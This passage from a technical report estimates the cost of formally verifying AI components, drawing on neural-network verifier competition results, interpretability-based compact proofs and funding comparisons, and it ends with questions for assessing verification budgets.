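In ordinary software, people write the behaviour into the code, so more code usually means more to prove. A learned model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set by training. The same 1,200 lines of nano-vLLM could run two models that behave very differently, but a price per line would be the same for both.

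Parameter count is a poor substitute because difficulty also depends on the model's design and on the question. The usual question is whether a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a small region. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of one photo in which each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that such problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently. Most verifiers for large networks are therefore designed to allow some inconclusive results.

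### What neural-network verifiers can do

An annual competition compares these tools on identical problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems, whose individual time limits added up to 147.5 hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a rented server with one GPU. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, its computing would have cost at most about $370.

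α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. That is an impressive result, but the networks and questions are far from a guarantee about a modern language model:

| Problem set | Parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the network give acceptable turn advice throughout a range of flight situations? |
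| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label stay the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255? |
| VGGNet16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Does the label stay the same when between one pixel and all of them change slightly? |
| Safety filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Does the filter give the same verdict on a sentence and its paraphrases? |

Transformers are the kind of network used in today's language models. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. They classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

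The proof for the chatbot filter doesn't cover the large language model that supplies its input. One version of the filter recognises medical questions that might lead to harmful advice. The language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small filter then classifies. If the language model gives a harmful question the wrong numbers, the filter can satisfy its specification and still let the question through.

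Harder problems quickly use up computing time. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each check and ran out of time on 2,994. Those timeouts alone took 832 hours, more than five times the limit for the whole competition.

Making a network larger can improve its accuracy but reduce the share of inputs a verifier can certify. One of Kaulen's classifiers labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% of them against small changes. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60.3%, and the share of checks that ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

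AI agents have reduced the work of building verifiers. Two people used Claude Code to write a new one, Vibecheck, in two months, and it came second in the competition with 3,108 problems solved. But verifiers can give wrong answers. Another entrant had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

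Text models are harder to verify than image models because checking small regions around known examples isn't enough. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

Verification can get further by looking inside the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on how single attention layers direct attention in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. Each sample took about a second. The result covers one layer near a few chosen inputs and doesn't bound what the model will write.

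### Compact proofs of a model's performance

Another approach is to prove how well a model performs across all its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tiny transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but larger models have too many possible inputs for this to be feasible.

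The researchers therefore studied how the models work. Each model pays far more attention to larger numbers and then copies the one that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use this explanation to check far fewer cases and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

The proof itself has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. The researchers then run the program on one model's weights, and the computation it performs counts as the length of the proof. They tried 102 methods on 151 models. These are the averages for four of them:

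| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation, and check fewer cases | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for limiting errors | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times less computing than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models were right 99.92% of the time, so the lower guarantees reflect gaps in the explanation. Each unexplained part adds a small error, and the proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way.

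Better explanations of how a model works can make proofs about it shorter and their bounds tighter. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) achieved both, compared with earlier explanations, by finding a new explanation for models trained on an algebra task. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the formal analysis to a part of small arithmetic models that earlier work had left unexplained.

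People wrote those proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and got a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model. They say the method isn't yet practical for large models.

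None of this work reports person-years, so it can't supply a unit cost even for small models. The same methods worked on all 151 models, each trained from a different random start, which suggests that upkeep could take little work in some cases. A safety problem remains, because a model proven to be 95% accurate can still fail on 5% of inputs, and those could include the dangerous ones.

### Adding a world model and a safety specification

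A guarantee that a model won't cause harm also needs a world model and a safety specification. The competition includes very small examples of both. One problem set covers nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers, such as a position and a speed. The network that the verification tools analyse has the physics built in. The tools check two properties across the whole permitted range of states, including that a system in a safe state stays in a safe state. The set's 12 problems had a combined time limit of about 20 minutes.

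That is a small example of guaranteed-safe AI, and the computing costs almost nothing. But the results don't include how long people spent on the equations or on checking that they match a real machine. A hospital can't be described with six numbers, so its budget would also have to cover the experts, data, audits and monitoring described earlier.

No finished project has published a price for those items at a realistic scale. ARIA's £5.4m of pilot projects could supply some of the first figures, if the teams record the hours spent on modelling and specification separately. Until then, the accurate entry is "unknown", with a fixed sum for a pilot, because multiplying the kernel budget by ten or a hundred would make a guess look like an estimate.

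### The budgets beside current funding

| Target | By hand | With AI | With AI, overrun and five years of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel | $7.1m–$10.7m | $3.3m–$6.9m | $6.4m–$12.2m |
| Run-time monitor | $0.8m–$2.3m | $0.6m–$1.5m | $2.0m–$5.1m |
| Core of a model server | $16.4m–$24.4m | $5.4m–$14.4m | $14.0m–$40.9m |
| A learned model's behaviour | No basis for an estimate | No basis | No basis |

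At $1.30 to the pound, each of ARIA's cybersecurity awards is worth about $3.3m to $4.6m. One award would easily cover the monitor. It also seems to cover the cheapest version of the kernel, but that kernel needs 8 person-years of work, and a team of four has only 5 in fifteen months. Without the security proofs, which take 4.1 person-years, the kernel would need 3.9. A team that proposes such a kernel for one award is probably leaving out confidentiality, or expecting AI to save more work than anyone has measured.

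The labour for the server core would take several awards to fund. Its highest estimate, $40.9m, is well below the $103m that DARPA spent on HACMS and about half of ARIA's £59m programme. Proving all of vLLM by hand would cost nearly four times as much as the ARIA programme at the linear rate. Current funding is therefore about the right size for components, provided someone else pays for upkeep after the grants end.

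### Questions for a proposed budget

A buyer can test a proposal by asking which input changes the total most, then recalculating with a less favourable value. If the bidder can't do this, the total probably didn't come from a calculation. The other questions are more specific:

| Question | Answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| What is the exact theorem, and what does it assume? | "The system will be verified safe", or a theorem with no list of assumptions |
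| Which lines does the proof cover, and what share of the running system are they? | A price for a small core beside a line count for the whole product |
| Which finished project supplied the unit cost, and what did its total include? | A proof-to-code ratio, or a forecast presented as a record |
| Who measured the saving from AI, and for what property? | A success rate on old theorems, or a saving on run-time errors applied to confidentiality |
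| What did the pilot cover? | Only easy lemmas, or no part of the system verified from specification to code |
| Who will review the specification, and how many lines must they read? | The agent that wrote it, or nobody with time in the budget |
| How often will the code change, and how far behind may the verified version fall? | No upkeep line, or "the AI will repair the proofs" without a log of past repairs |
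| What happens when spending reaches 1.4 times the estimate? | No smaller theorem to fall back on, and no further money |
| Could an existing verified component or a run-time check do the job? | Nobody has priced the alternative |
| For a learned model, how large is the network, and which inputs does the guarantee cover? | A test network thousands of times smaller than the real one, or only inputs close to known examples |
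| Who will build the world model, and how will they find its mistakes? | A cost of zero, or an exact price with no precedent |
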